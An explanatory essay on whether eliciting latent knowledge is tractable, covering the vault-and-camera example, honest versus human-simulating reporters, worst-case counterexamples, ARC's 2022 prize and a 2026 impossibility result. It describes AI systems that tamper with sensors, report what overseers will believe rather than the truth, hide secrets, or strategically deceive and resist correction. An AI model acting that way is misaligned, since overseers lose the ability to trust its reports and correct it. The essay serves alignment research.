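# Is eliciting latent knowledge too intractable to deserve research investment?

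## What is eliciting latent knowledge, and what would make it intractable?

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows, including facts that its overseers cannot check. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) named the problem and gave its standard example in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Paul Christiano founded, published the report and said in its announcement that the core difficulty is learning how to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

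"Latent" knowledge is hidden from the person asking. The 2021 report left this open, and *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) makes it explicit. The AI may have access to something the person cannot see, or both may have the same data and the AI may infer more from it. The paper illustrates the second case with a drone that streams its camera and laser scans to a human operator. The operator receives every point of the laser scan but cannot interpret it, while the drone's model may have a good estimate of an object's size and distance.

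Whether ELK is worth researching depends a good deal on what makes it hard. This is easiest to see in the 2021 example.

### The vault and its camera

The SmartVault is an imaginary building that guards a diamond. It has a camera and far too many actuators for a person to operate well, so an AI system operates them. Its central component is the predictor, a model that uses the camera feed and a candidate sequence of actions to predict the footage the camera would record if the vault carried out those actions. People rate samples of predicted footage, and another model learns to predict their ratings. A search procedure then looks through many action sequences for one whose predicted footage gets a high rating, and the vault executes it.

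Many of the plans found this way are too complicated for anyone to follow. That is harmless as long as good footage means the diamond is safe, but the ratings depend only on the footage. In Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), a blog essay on the report, a thief tapes a photograph of the diamond to the front of the lens. If the photograph is good enough, a plan that allows this produces the same footage as a plan that keeps the diamond on its pedestal. Both plans get the same rating, so the search doesn't favor the one that protects the diamond, even if nothing in the system is trying to deceive anyone.

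The predictor correctly forecast that the camera would go on showing a diamond after the diamond was gone. It could hardly have done so unless something in its internal computation tracked the photograph, which the owners don't know about. In this sense, Christiano and colleagues write, the predictor "knows" about the tampering.

More cameras would help for a while, but Christiano and colleagues don't want to rely on them. A sophisticated enough plan might get around any set of sensors, and an owner who has to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the vault's own AI is already in a bad position. They would rather ask the system, using an added component called the reporter, which shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions in ordinary language, such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" If the answers were honest, the people rating plans could reject every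 plan that involves tampering without understanding how the tampering works.

### Two reporters with the same score

The obvious way to train a reporter is to use cases so simple that people are sure of the answer, and hope that it stays honest in hard cases. Christiano and colleagues suggest producing the simple cases by having a weak AI run the vault, so that people can easily see any tampering it attempts.

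At least two different reporters fit such data. The direct translator translates the predictor's own model of the world into human terms, which is the desired outcome. The human simulator predicts what a person would believe after watching the footage and gives that as its answer. Here is how each would answer the question about the pedestal.

| What happens | What the camera shows | Human label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
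|---|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays where it is | A diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief carries it off in full view | An empty pedestal | No | No | No |
| A thief clumsily holds a photograph to the lens | A diamond, and fingers round the edge | No | No | No |
| A thief swaps in a perfect photograph, unseen | A diamond | Yes, wrongly | No | Yes |

The two reporters differ only in the last row, which cannot go into the training set as a correct example because nobody watching could label it correctly. Let *z* be the predictor's internal state, *v* the footage and *a* the actions. The direct translator computes *T*(*z*), and the human simulator computes *H*(*v*, *a*), the conclusion a person would draw from the footage and the actions. The training labels are also *H*(*v*, *a*), because people produce them by looking at *v* and *a*. If the developers have chosen only cases in which people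 are right, then *T*(*z*) = *H*(*v*, *a*) in every one of them, so the two reporters have identical loss (the error score that training tries to reduce) and the data favor neither.

Labelling mistakes make the problem worse. Suppose one of 10,000 labels is wrong. The human simulator reproduces the mistake and matches all 10,000, while the direct translator matches 9,999, so training mildly favours the simulator even though the translator is the reporter we want.

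The direct translator and the human simulator work very differently internally. Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with Bayes nets, which are networks of variables with arrows showing which depends on which. Suppose the predictor's net has a variable for what is at each point in space, and the human's has a single variable for the diamond, with values like "inside the vault" or "in a robber's pack". The direct translator searches the predictor's variables for the diamond and sets the human's variable to match. The human simulator does not use the variables for points in space, and instead reruns the human's reasoning on the footage and the actions.

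The translation is short in this example, but the model's concepts may not correspond neatly to human ones, a situation known as ontology mismatch. Direct translation could then become long and messy, while simulating a person would stay about as hard as before.

The problem does not depend on the vault example. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), a paper on training language models for stronger oversight than their developers can yet provide, uses the same two terms for a model that reports what it internally represents and one that reports what a human judge would infer from limited evidence.

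### Which failures count

Christiano and colleagues do not formally define what it means for a neural network to "know" something. They limit themselves to what they call the narrow version of ELK, which covers unambiguous questions that the model answers wrongly despite knowing better. A failure counts against a method only if the critic can argue that the model understands the question, that its answer is plainly wrong, and that it knows the answer is wrong. An ability to predict how people answer all sorts of hypothetical questions about diamonds and rooms would be good evidence that the model understands. If it correctly predicted an event's visible consequences while denying that the event happened, that would be good evidence that it knows its answer is wrong.

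Much falls outside narrow ELK. In one of their examples, tiny machines in Bob's brain influence his neurons. Alice asks Bob for a random number, and he says seven. The reporter can attribute this answer to randomness, because the human questioner had no better explanation to begin with. Then Alice asks for the capital of France. Bob says "Paris", but a machine has replaced the part of his brain that would normally recall the fact. A reporter that attributes this answer to Bob's schooling is unambiguously wrong, and narrow ELK rules it out. The reporter has to warn the questioner that the ordinary explanation is false, but it doesn't have to explain the machine.

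Christiano and colleagues think there is a good chance that solving narrow ELK would be enough to deploy powerful AI safely. They argue that if AI systems keep people safe and leave them room to grow wiser, people can put off the difficult questions about what they want. And in a world that is going well, it should be clear whether people are alive and healthy. They acknowledge that narrow ELK would not cover an advertisement that slowly changes somebody's values in a way no human would recognise as manipulation, and they hope to deal with that by other means.

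### Worst-case theory and experiments

The 2021 report poses ELK as a worst-case problem, meaning that a solution must work however the model thinks. Researchers look for one by alternately proposing methods and describing situations in which those methods fail. A successful training method would need about as much computation as ordinary training, leave the model about as fast and capable, and never produce an answer that the model unambiguously knows is worse than another.

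In empirical ELK, researchers instead take existing models and try to recover knowledge that the models have but do not state. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained language models to keep a secret. One model writes replies that fit a female user but denies knowing the user's gender when asked. The researchers then tested ways to extract the secret, scoring each by whether it helped a second language model, acting as auditor, to guess it. Empirical ELK succeeds when its methods recover unstated knowledge from real models more reliably than simple methods do.

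The same result can be a success under one standard and a failure under the other. If a technique extracts the secret from nine models out of ten, an experimenter would probably consider that worth a good paper. In the worst-case game, the technique fails if the tenth model is plausible, even if nobody has built that model yet.

### Tractability, and four complaints

The tractability of a problem is how much progress on it an additional unit of research effort buys. People who compare causes for funding set it beside importance, which is how much good a solution would do, and neglectedness, which is how little effort already goes in. Holden Karnofsky developed the framework around 2013 at GiveWell Labs, later Open Philanthropy. The EA Forum, a discussion site for people who try to work out where money and effort do the most good, gives a version from late 2014 by Owen Cotton-Barratt, which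 turns the three into ratios:

```
importance    = good done / % of the problem solved
tractability  = % of the problem solved / % increase in resources
neglectedness = % increase in resources / extra person or dollar
```

Multiplying the three factors cancels the middle units and leaves the good done per extra person or dollar. A problem can matter enormously and have almost nobody working on it, but still be intractable, meaning that more work on it achieves little.

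Critics give four main reasons for expecting ELK to be like that.

The worst-case standard may be too demanding. Under it, a method that would work on every model anyone is likely to build still fails if someone can describe a plausible model that defeats it.

Researchers also have no trustworthy labels for what a model believes, as distinct from what is true. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest, because such labels require claims about a model's beliefs and goals that are hard to establish and may be "underdetermined".

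Feedback on research into eliciting latent knowledge is weak. Christiano and colleagues report that many machine learning researchers doubt theoretical alignment work because it lacks good feedback loops. Experiments give quick feedback, but they may mislead if later models work differently from current ones.

Finally, the results are hard to publish. *An alignment journal coming soon* (MacKinlay and Riedel, 2026) describes foundational work that deserves more rigorous assessment than a blog post gets but lacks "the right shape" for a machine learning conference, for example because it does not improve scores on an accepted benchmark.

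### Four things "intractable" can mean

Some people who call ELK intractable mean that it is impossible, so further effort could at most prove that no method exists. In 2021 Christiano put the chance that worst-case ELK can be solved at perhaps 50%, so researchers have considered impossibility from the start. Friedl and colleagues have since proved an impossibility theorem about training strategies that rely on feedback and look only at behaviour. A theorem about one class of methods doesn't rule out the others, so a claim of impossibility always needs to specify which methods it covers.

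A weaker claim is that ELK is possible, but that finding a method might take many researchers many years, or that running one might take a great deal of computation. Christiano and colleagues define the problem as finding a solution that uses only a little more computation than training the same model without one. A method that tripled the computation would therefore fail by their definition, though a developer with money to spare might be very glad to have it.

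It may also be impossible to measure success at ELK. Someone could find a method that works and be unable to show it, because no one can tell what the model believed in the cases that matter. The shortage of labels that Smith and colleagues describe suggests this problem. If they are right, having more people invent methods will help little until someone finds a way to evaluate those methods.

Finally, the problem may be badly posed. If there is no fact of the matter about what a network believes, then asking it to report its beliefs has no definite meaning. The demand for a solution that works in the worst case might also be badly posed, because it could cover kinds of mind that training never produces. A solution could then exist but be more than anyone needs. Christiano and colleagues partly share this worry. They expect many of the questions in alignment theory to turn out "subtly mis-posed",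 and they don't really expect a formal definition of ELK until somebody has solved it. A researcher who comes to think ELK is badly posed has reason to restate it, which is also research that needs funding, whereas a proof that no method could work would be a reason to stop.

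## Does the worst-case standard make the problem harder than it needs to be?

Christiano and colleagues do their research as a game for two players. The builder proposes a way to train the reporter, and the breaker looks for a situation in which that training would produce a dishonest one. A round has five steps:

1. The builder proposes a training strategy.
2. The breaker describes a test case, including how the predictor works inside and how the people who label the data reason.
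3. The builder describes the reporter that training ought to find in that test case.
4. The breaker describes a bad reporter that training could find instead.
5. The builder can argue that the test case is implausible, perhaps by asking for details until a contradiction turns up, or that training would find the good reporter after all.

If the builder wins the argument in step 5, the breaker has to come up with another test case. Otherwise the builder needs another strategy. A strategy that survives long and serious attempts to break it is ready for experiments.

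For a failure to count in narrow ELK, the breaker must show that the model understands the question, that its answer is unambiguously wrong, and that it knows the answer is wrong. If a thief swaps the diamond for a convincing fake, and the predictor understands ordinary talk about diamonds, the breaker can show all three.

The strategy must not fail if the predictor works as described in the test case, "regardless of how likely that is", so the breaker does not have to show that the case is likely. Most complaints about the standard are objections to this rule, and the rounds that Christiano and colleagues played show how much it matters.

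### Four attempts at better training data

Training on easy questions fails because a human simulator answers all of them correctly. The natural fix is to get the labels from someone who knows more than the people watching the video. A trusted person could operate the vault by hand, try to fool the observers, and then report what happened.

Suppose someone searching the camera's software could think of a hundred vulnerabilities. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42 and builds a plan around number 9. An observer thinks of 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign of them, and decides the camera is fine. A reporter that simulates this observer gets the answer wrong in training, as the builder hoped.

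The breaker replies with a better simulator, which checks all hundred vulnerabilities, as a very patient observer might, and finds number 9. The operator planned the attack using human concepts, so a reporter that reasons as well as possible with those concepts can match the operator's labels. The reporter fails later, when the vault's AI finds an attack that relies on a fact about transistors that no human knows.

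If the problem is human ignorance, people could learn more by using AI assistants to help run experiments and test hypotheses. The operator could then use this improved understanding to plan attacks. Researchers have proposed several ways to make such assistants trustworthy, including debate, in which AI systems argue in front of a human judge. Christiano and colleagues assume, in the builder's favor, that these proposals work.

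The breaker replies that people and their assistants may need more computation to reach the predictor's understanding through scientific work than gradient descent needed to produce it. Gradient descent adjusts a network's parameters step by step to reduce its errors. A future version of AlphaFold, the system that predicts the shapes of proteins, might take much less computation to train than a model that can also explain why a protein folds as it does. A solution to ELK is allowed only slightly more computation than ordinary training, so the assistants may run out before people understand everything the predictor has learned. A reporter that simulates the best-informed people possible within that limit will then pass every test and miss some of the tampering.

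Imitative generalization is meant to avoid this drawback. It searches over possible changes to a person's model of the world. For each change, a learned model predicts how the person would forecast the video after adopting it, and the search keeps the change that gives the best forecasts. With luck, this gives people as good a world model as the search's computation can find, which they can use to label the data.

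The search selects for good forecasts, and the best forecasting model may have no variable for "diamond" or "robber". This problem is called ontology mismatch. Someone who adopted such a model could predict the video very well and still be unable to say whether the diamond was in the room. The builder hopes that the search will instead add facts about transistors and leave those two concepts as they were.

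The mismatch could take several forms. An AI might think in atoms where people think in solid objects, though Christiano and colleagues don't think this very likely. It might forecast social change from principles about memes that never refer to any individual's beliefs. The researchers worry most about a messy mismatch, in which the model's way of thinking is neither higher-level nor lower-level than ours and may not consist of what a person would call abstractions. Large language models already gave them some grounds for this worry in 2021, because people could recognise some of the models' computation but could not make sense of quite a lot of it.

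They leave open the possibility that translation could work. Suppose aliens who were simulating our universe gave us the code and a computer to run it on. We might have needed tens of thousands of years to discover those rules ourselves. By running the simulation, we might find the parts that correspond to tables and people within a few years, and it might be obvious when we had got it right. But nobody has spelled out how to recognise the right correspondence for any model, and a search for a correspondence that merely fits the labels can still return the human simulator.

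### Penalising the human simulator

All four attempts change the data. The Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, which announced a contest held in early 2022, says that better data probably can't solve ELK and that a method will have to use the model's structure as well as its behaviour. The theorem that Friedl and colleagues proved in 2026 is relevant to this suspicion.

The other half of the game therefore uses regularisers, which are penalties that training adds for some property of the reporter besides its answers:

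```
total loss = errors on the training questions + penalty on the reporter
```

If the labels are correct, the direct translator and the human simulator make the same errors, so training selects whichever has the smaller penalty. The builder needs to find a property whose penalty is always larger for the simulator.

A complexity penalty favors the direct translator over the human simulator only if the translator is simpler. That looks plausible, since the simulator has to contain a whole model of how a person reasons about the world, while the translator only has to specify where each human concept is in the predictor. But the translator's length may grow with the size of the predictor, while the simulator's stays fixed. Let *s* be the length of the simplest human simulator and *t*(*n*) the length of the simplest direct translator for a predictor of size *n*. To defeat the penalty, the breaker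 needs only one plausible *n* for which *t*(*n*) > *s*.

Christiano and colleagues imagine a reporter that has to count the people in a room using a predictor that represents the world first as rigid bodies, then as molecules, then atoms, then fields. Each step makes the translation longer. They admit that the example isn't very realistic and that the physical world has only finite complexity, but they expect other kinds of mismatch to have the same effect.

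A penalty on computation time does better. The predictor has already computed what happened to the diamond, so the translator can reuse the result, while the simulator has to work through the human model again. Reading off an answer could be slow if the predictor had, say, 10<sup>13</sup> variables and the answer depended on many of them, but the computation that the translator saves might also grow with the size of the predictor.

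To defeat this, the breaker has to assume that the reasoning in the training questions is fairly easy for the simulator. The builder can't just add something very hard, like decrypting a message, because the predictor can't do that either and both reporters would fail. The builder needs questions that take much more computation for the simulator than for the translator. Christiano and colleagues couldn't guarantee a supply of such questions, but they couldn't rule out a clever way of producing them either. They thought this counterexample left far more hope than the earlier ones.

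Another penalty relies on the predictor computing the forecast footage last. The translator needs only the facts about the diamond, which the predictor computes earlier, whereas the simulator needs the footage. The builder therefore penalises reliance on late, or "downstream", results. Suppose a thief puts a fake screen in front of the camera, takes the diamond and leaves, and much later the screen rips. The translator can answer "no" as soon as the predictor has inferred the theft, but the simulator can't answer until the predictor has predicted whether the screen will rip.

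The breaker responds with a more careful thief, who first tampers with the camera so well that no one could ever notice, and then steals the diamond only if the theft can go undetected. Once the camera has been tampered with, it is clear that nobody will believe a theft happened, even though the thief may not go ahead with it. A dishonest reporter could say "yes" as soon as it can tell that either the diamond is safe or people will think it is, so it could often stop earlier than an honest one. If stopping earlier ever helps in training, training can select this reporter, which will say "yes" even if the careful thief has stolen the diamond.

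The breaker has to make stronger assumptions as the game goes on. The breaker can defeat training on easy questions by assuming only that a network could learn to imitate its labellers. Defeating the downstream penalty requires an enormous predictor for which every further step of inference takes a lot of computation, and situations in which a person's mistaken belief can be predicted before the truth can. Christiano and colleagues describe their own counterargument to penalizing inconsistent answers across many different inputs as "very far from watertight".

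The assumptions also accumulate. In *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals*, ARC considered ideas from several outsiders, who hoped that extra sensors or experiments would expose tampering, or that covert tampering would resemble visible tampering. The contest announcement then listed nine properties that make ELK hard. Two of them are that there may be no later action that reveals the tampering, and that undetectable tampering may look to humans nothing like detectable tampering. A new proposal had to work when all nine held at once, or show that some were impossible or incompatible. The announcement concedes that such situations "may or may not come up in practice".

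### The case against letting one story decide

The complaint that one story can defeat an otherwise reliable method is reasonable. The networks in the stories are also strange. In the main test case, the AI and the human both think by doing inference in Bayes nets, and nobody expects a trained network to be that tidy.

Buck Shlegeris (2021), in *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, makes a distinction that strengthens the objection, although the essay isn't about ELK. An AI working against its overseers will look for any hole they left, so a single hole is fatal. Gradient descent isn't working against anyone, so if it could in principle produce a few rare and dangerous models, the risk depends on how common they are among the models it might produce. By this reasoning, if training found the direct translator 99 times in 100, the existence of an equally good human simulator would be a 1%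 risk but wouldn't refute the method.

In the vault, though, the planner does in effect search for holes, because it keeps whatever plans get the best ratings. If the finished reporter is wrong about some rare kind of tampering, the planner may well find a plan that uses it, because such plans can look excellent. So Shlegeris's argument weakens the case for assuming the worst about which reporter training will find, but it barely weakens the case for assuming the worst about that reporter's answers once a powerful planner depends on them.

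Christiano and colleagues hope to use a worst-case solution to build a reward signal so reliable that people would be happy for an AI to maximise it. Alex Turner argues against strategies of this kind in *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* (2022). He says that nobody needs an objective that is safe for a smart agent to optimise directly, and that producing one seems harder than the whole of alignment. If he is right, a much less reliable reporter could still be well worth having.

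Defenders of the worst-case standard have a fairly good answer to the objection about strange minds. They say a real network will be messy, but some of what it does will probably resemble Bayesian inference, and it would be odd for a method to work on the messy network and fail on the simple one. Christiano also says in *My research methodology* (2021), an essay that predates the ELK report, that he knows of no alignment scheme that works because a model is complicated. A bigger and messier model is more likely to contain some neuron that people can understand, but they are less likely to understand every part of it.

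This addresses the complaint that Bayes nets are too simple, but it does much less to address the breaker's freedom to choose the sizes. A story in which the gap between direct translation and human simulation is "arbitrarily large" doesn't establish whether direct translation is longer in an actual network. Christiano and colleagues partly concede this. One of their penalties applies to reporters that would work with many different predictors, since a direct translator should work only with its own. They think this penalty has significant promise when the reporter is much simpler than the predictor, a case they call "apparently typical".

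Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, asked in the comments on the methodology essay how to tell when a failure story is compelling enough to send the builder back to work. Christiano answered that he treats a story as plausible until somebody shows otherwise, which is "a pretty low bar".

The bar does exclude some stories. In one of Christiano's stories against imitative generalization, an AI models the world atom by atom and reads its video data straight off the simulation. The story contradicts itself, because the computer running the simulation would have to be part of what it simulates. Christiano calls this a temporary relief, because the AI could instead use a rougher model that is still lower-level than ours, or simply alien, and then the old difficulty comes back. A builder who finds a contradiction in one story therefore often has to deal with a repaired version, and no rule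 limits how many times the breaker can repair it.

### Why Christiano chose the standard anyway

Christiano agrees that his standard is much higher than that of ordinary practice and may be impossible to meet. He still thinks the work could be easier.

One reason to use the worst-case standard is that thinking of a single way an algorithm could fail usually takes less time than finding out how it behaves in practice. The ELK report claims that its authors can examine many strategies on paper in the time it would take to implement one. Researchers can also start with toy cases, because a method that has to work everywhere has to work in a small Bayes net, and they can discard any method that fails there.

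A successful method that assumes little about the model is also more likely to keep working as AI changes. Christiano and colleagues fear that a technique for roughly human-level systems could fail soon after systems pass that level, leaving little time to find another. Experiments on today's models might not reveal the problem in advance.

Finally, he expects failure to be informative. If no method works, he thinks researchers will probably find some simple "hard cases" in which misalignment looks inevitable, and be able to partly explain why. Shlegeris describes cryptography in similar terms. Cryptographers assume that an eavesdropper reads every message, although usually nobody is listening. They either find a scheme that works under that assumption, and therefore in every milder situation, or learn that they must keep the eavesdropper out by some other means.

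Christiano guessed that there was a 25–50% chance of finding an alignment strategy for which nobody could tell a plausible story of "egregious misalignment", meaning an AI that strategically deceives people and resists correction. That estimate covers alignment generally, not just ELK. He bases it largely on "a soup of optimistic intuitions", but lists feasibility among his biggest concerns about the method.

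Christiano's optimism comes partly from theoretical computer science and mathematics, where he says people surprisingly often either solve a problem or get a clear picture of why they can't. Alignment fits that pattern imperfectly because its problem statement is so imprecise. Nobody can write down every relevant detail of a world in which an AI deceives its owners, the way a theorist can write down a graph on which an algorithm is slow. Christiano cites early cryptography as a precedent, since it began with informal stories about how someone might learn a secret and only gradually arrived at formal definitions of security.

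The rest is an intuition about which failures are avoidable in principle. Asked about it in the comments, he compared egregious misalignment to a malicious zip file that makes a computer log its owner's keystrokes. He thinks careful programmers should be able to prevent that entirely, whatever turns out to be true about compression. He has no such intuition about a bridge that stands up in the worst case, and doesn't see why one should be possible. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) objected that nobody can yet show in concrete detail what the careful code would look like for AI. Whether the worst-case standard is too strict depends largely on whether honest reporting is more like the zip file or the bridge. If it is more like the bridge, the standard requires a guarantee that engineers sensibly do without.

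Even Christiano wanted worst-case theory and empirical work to go on in parallel. He thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that no big theoretical insights were coming and that empirical work was all that mattered. He expected spending on applied work to exceed spending on theory by orders of magnitude, even if the theory succeeded.

The promise of informative failure is the reason that matters most for tractability, because it means research can produce something useful even if no method exists. By the end of 2021, that promise had only partly come true. Christiano and colleagues had defeated every strategy they had thought of, but they could no longer tell whether there was one fundamental difficulty or a series of technical ones with particular approaches. They said a counterexample that cleanly captured a fundamental difficulty would itself be major progress, and that nobody had produced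 one. They were optimistic about making significant progress by the end of 2022, either towards a solution or towards understanding why the problem is hard. Christiano estimated a 25% chance of progress within a year that would qualitatively change the picture.

### A critic who thinks the test is too easy

Lowering the standard wouldn't satisfy everyone. Nate Soares of MIRI argues in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022) that work on ELK mostly assumes the hard part away. He makes the case in an imaginary conversation with a defender of ELK, and warns that he may be misrepresenting the real researchers.

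Soares expects a "sharp left turn", in which an AI's abilities suddenly generalise far beyond its training. Much of the new ability might come from somewhere other than gradient descent, as human technology came from culture and not from genes. He imagines someone scanning the brains of mammals throughout their evolution, with tools that decode the visual cortex and keep working well into the primates. Then one species invents language and abstract mathematics, and the tools are of little use for reading its thoughts about topology. A reporter could become unable to interpret its predictor in the same way. If the reporter became more capable along with the predictor, people would need a way to keep the reporter honest through the same jump.

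Soares's worry is not yet a counterexample under the rules of the game, because he doesn't describe a particular computation and show how a particular reporter gets it wrong. But the Bayes-net test case leaves out much of what worries him. Christiano and colleagues treated predictors that develop their own learning or goal-directed search as a separate difficulty, for which they had only a rough hope. They couldn't say whether ontology mismatch was 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty.

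Answering Shlegeris's question about how often bad models turn up requires choosing a population of models to count over. We can count bad models among today's networks, but if Soares is right about the jump, we may learn little from that about the networks for which people most need ELK. If capabilities grow more smoothly, a method's success on each generation is decent evidence about the next, and the worst-case demand becomes much less urgent.

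### The 2022 prize

In January and February 2022, ARC invited anyone to play the builder, and entrants could win prizes without solving ELK. ARC offered $5,000 for any strategy that handled all the known counterexamples, and $50,000 for a proposal that it hadn't considered and that either seemed promising enough or took a new idea to break.

*ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports that 25 people submitted 30 proposals before mid-January, and eight of them received a total of $70,000. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* (2022) reports 197 proposals in the final count. ARC gave 32 of them prizes of between $5,000 and $20,000 and another 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. No proposal won $50,000 or solved ELK.

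The most common idea among the prizewinners was to reward a reporter for being useful to a second AI, for example one that tries to guess the predictor's internal activations. Honest answers should be more useful than a human simulator's because they carry information about hidden events. But a reporter could also pass information through its choice of words, or through arbitrary answers to questions that people can't check. Entrants responded by restricting the wording and requiring the answers to be consistent with one another. The breaker then had to assume that the world contains enough unrelated details to carry a hidden message anyway. For instance, events on the dark side of the moon may have no bearing on any other answer. ARC judged this to be a substantive extra assumption and awarded prizes to the proposals that forced the breaker to make it.

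Another winning idea is close to what many machine learning researchers already expect to work. Developers would train a series of gradually stronger predictors, each with its own reporter. The first predictor is simple enough that honest translation is the easiest way to answer, and each later reporter needs only a small update, so honesty carries over. The breaker supposes that at some point a predictor begins to use a fundamentally new way of forecasting, at first with very little weight. The reporter would need a whole new translator for it, and simulating a human might be simpler. The reporter could then be honest about only some of the predictor's knowledge. Experiments could investigate whether networks acquire new ways of forecasting like this, but the contest didn't require any.

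ARC's contest awarded 32 prizes but produced no solution, and the most telling evidence from it is how much the entries overlapped. When ARC announced the contest, it said it had explored only a small fraction of the possible strategies. Afterwards it reported that most submissions took approaches it had also considered, and that it had underestimated how much different people's proposals would converge. This suggests that clever newcomers working for a few weeks mostly rediscover the same ideas, so more of the same effort would probably have produced less and less. That supports the claim that the problem is intractable, at least when people work on it this way.

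The contest is weak evidence that no solution exists. It lasted about six weeks, and a major purpose was to help people understand the problem well enough to start contributing. ARC both produced the counterexamples and judged the proposals, and it admits to many "fuzzy judgment calls" and to slightly inconsistent standards between the two halves of the contest. To defeat the proposals that won prizes for beating the known counterexamples, ARC also had to assume something more about the world. We can therefore learn almost nothing from the contest about how often these methods would fail on networks that people actually train.

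### What a lower standard would leave unsolved

Relaxing the worst-case standard removes some of the difficulty. The counterexample to AI-assisted science depends on the limit on computation, so it may not apply to a developer who can afford many times the cost of ordinary training. The counterexamples to the penalties on complexity, computation time and downstream variables depend on sizes and computation times that the breaker chose. If direct translation is shorter or faster than human simulation in real networks, those penalties might work there even though they fail in the worst case.

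The worst-case standard accounts for only part of the difficulty posed by ontology mismatch. The standard lets the breaker assume a mismatch as severe as the argument requires. The actual severity in a given network is an empirical question, and even a moderate mismatch might still make honest translation hard.

The problem with training on easy questions remains under any standard. It can arise even if the AI thinks in familiar ways, as long as the labels come from humans and humans would get some cases wrong. Someone who follows Shlegeris in asking how often training produces a direct translator has to distinguish translators from simulators. The two give different answers only where human labels can't be trusted. A lower standard would make it easier to find a method that works, but researchers would still lack the labels needed to check one.

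## Has training a model to report what it knows been proved impossible?

Friedl and colleagues proved a narrower result in their June 2026 paper than the impossibility its title suggests. Suppose developers train a model only on feedback about its answers, and nothing they know about the training favors one capable model over another. Then they can't be certain of getting an honest model, even if all the feedback was correct. How much this rules out depends on what the paper means by "honest", "capable" and "favors".

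### Diagrams of who can see what

The proofs use causal influence diagrams, in which each node is a variable, such as the temperature, and an arrow from one node to another means that the first directly affects the second. Circles are chance events, squares are an agent's decisions, and diamonds are the utility, which is the score the agent is trained to maximise. An arrow into a square means that the agent knows the value of the variable at the arrow's start when it decides.

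In the paper's main example, an AI reads weather reports and answers questions about the weather. A report gives the temperature, the rainfall and the wind speed, so each of these has an arrow into the square for the AI's answer. The report doesn't mention sunshine, but sunshine affects the measurements, so the AI may be able to guess whether the sun was out.

A variable is observable for a decision-maker if it has an arrow into the decision, and latent if it doesn't. It can be latent for one person and observable for another. Astronomers had inferred Neptune's existence from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, but it was latent for all of them until Johann Galle pointed a telescope at it in September 1846. Sunshine is latent for developers who see only the reports that the AI sees. They can't check an answer about sunshine, so the diagram has no arrow from sunshine to the score.

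The circumstances can also change. In one version of the example, the wind gauge jams and always shows "no wind". If the AI's answers are checked against another station and it learns about the jam, it should stop repeating the reading and estimate the wind from the other measurements. Friedl and colleagues call an agent robustly capable if it adopts the highest-scoring policy under every such change. No real system is that good, but some of the proofs only require the agent to be optimal in the circumstances that come up in training.

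A training strategy consists of a score computed from what the developers can observe, a way of collecting data, and an algorithm that uses the data to train an agent. The strategy solves ELK if the trained agent is capable and answers honestly, including about variables the developers can't observe.

### Honest answers and true ones

A truthful answer matches the world, and an honest answer matches what the agent thinks is most likely. To keep the two apart, the paper uses one diagram for the world as it is and another for the world as the agent takes it to be. Let *o* be what the agent observes, and let Pr<sub>A</sub> be the probabilities in the agent's own model. The answer *y* to a question about the variable *Y* is honest if

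```
Pr_A(Y = y | o)  ≥  Pr_A(Y = ŷ | o)    for every possible value ŷ
```

A football referee can be honest and still be wrong. If the linesmen are right 99% of the time, a referee who follows them makes an honest mistake when they are wrong. Another referee, whose linesmen are perfect, also makes an honest mistake by overruling a correct call in the belief that somebody has bribed them.

The definition requires a best guess, regardless of how confident the agent is. Suppose the vault's AI gives a 40% chance that the diamond is safe, 35% that a thief has taken it, and 25% that a thief has swapped it for a fake. Asked which of these happened, it honestly answers that the diamond is safe, even though it gives a 60% chance that the diamond is gone. The owner would much rather have the percentages. Friedl and colleagues chose best guesses partly because today's language models mostly make plain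 assertions. They acknowledge that other readings of a question would need other definitions.

Developers usually can't see what a model believes, so they can't reward honesty directly, but they can reward true answers when they know the truth. Theorem 4.1 gives some support for doing so. If an agent's observations are enough to settle a question, then above some level of capability its best guess is always correct. For such an agent, the honest policies and the truthful policies are the same.

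The proof builds on a 2024 result by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt, two of the paper's five authors. They showed that an agent that performs nearly optimally under all changes of circumstance must have a nearly accurate causal model of its environment. Let δ be the agent's regret, meaning the score it loses by not following the best policy. The probabilities in its model are then wrong by at most *C*δ, for some constant *C*. Since the observations settle the question, a perfect model would give the true answer a probability of 1, so the agent's model gives it at least 1 − *C*δ. If *C*δ is below one half, the true answer therefore has the highest probability in the agent's model.

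Theorem 4.1 is the encouraging part of the paper because it means that rewarding truth also rewards honesty. It holds for almost all environments in which the best policy depends on the circumstances and the agent's answer affects only its score. The difficulty arises with questions that the developers can't check.

### Two goals, one set of scores

The paper illustrates this with a model that learns to judge whether code is correct. Suppose an engineer labels 1,000 snippets correctly (the number is invented). A model that reports what it believes will match all 1,000 labels if it knows enough about code. A model that predicts the engineer's verdict will match them all too. Friedl and colleagues call this second model an evaluation simulator, because the evaluator could be a program or a committee, but it is otherwise the same as the 2021 report's human simulator.

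If both models then reviewed 100 harder snippets, 30 of which contained a flaw that the engineer would miss, the honest model would report all 30 flaws and the simulator would report none of them. If the same engineer graded this batch, the simulator would score 100 and the honest model 70.

Lemma 1 generalizes the example. Suppose an intended goal and a wrong one have the same best policies throughout training, but in some other situation every policy that is best for the wrong goal is very bad for the intended one. If training may output any agent that is optimal in training, it may output one that pursues the wrong goal. The proof considers an agent that pursues the wrong goal optimally everywhere. In training, its policies are also the best ones for the intended goal, so training may output it, even though it does very badly at the intended goal in the other situation.

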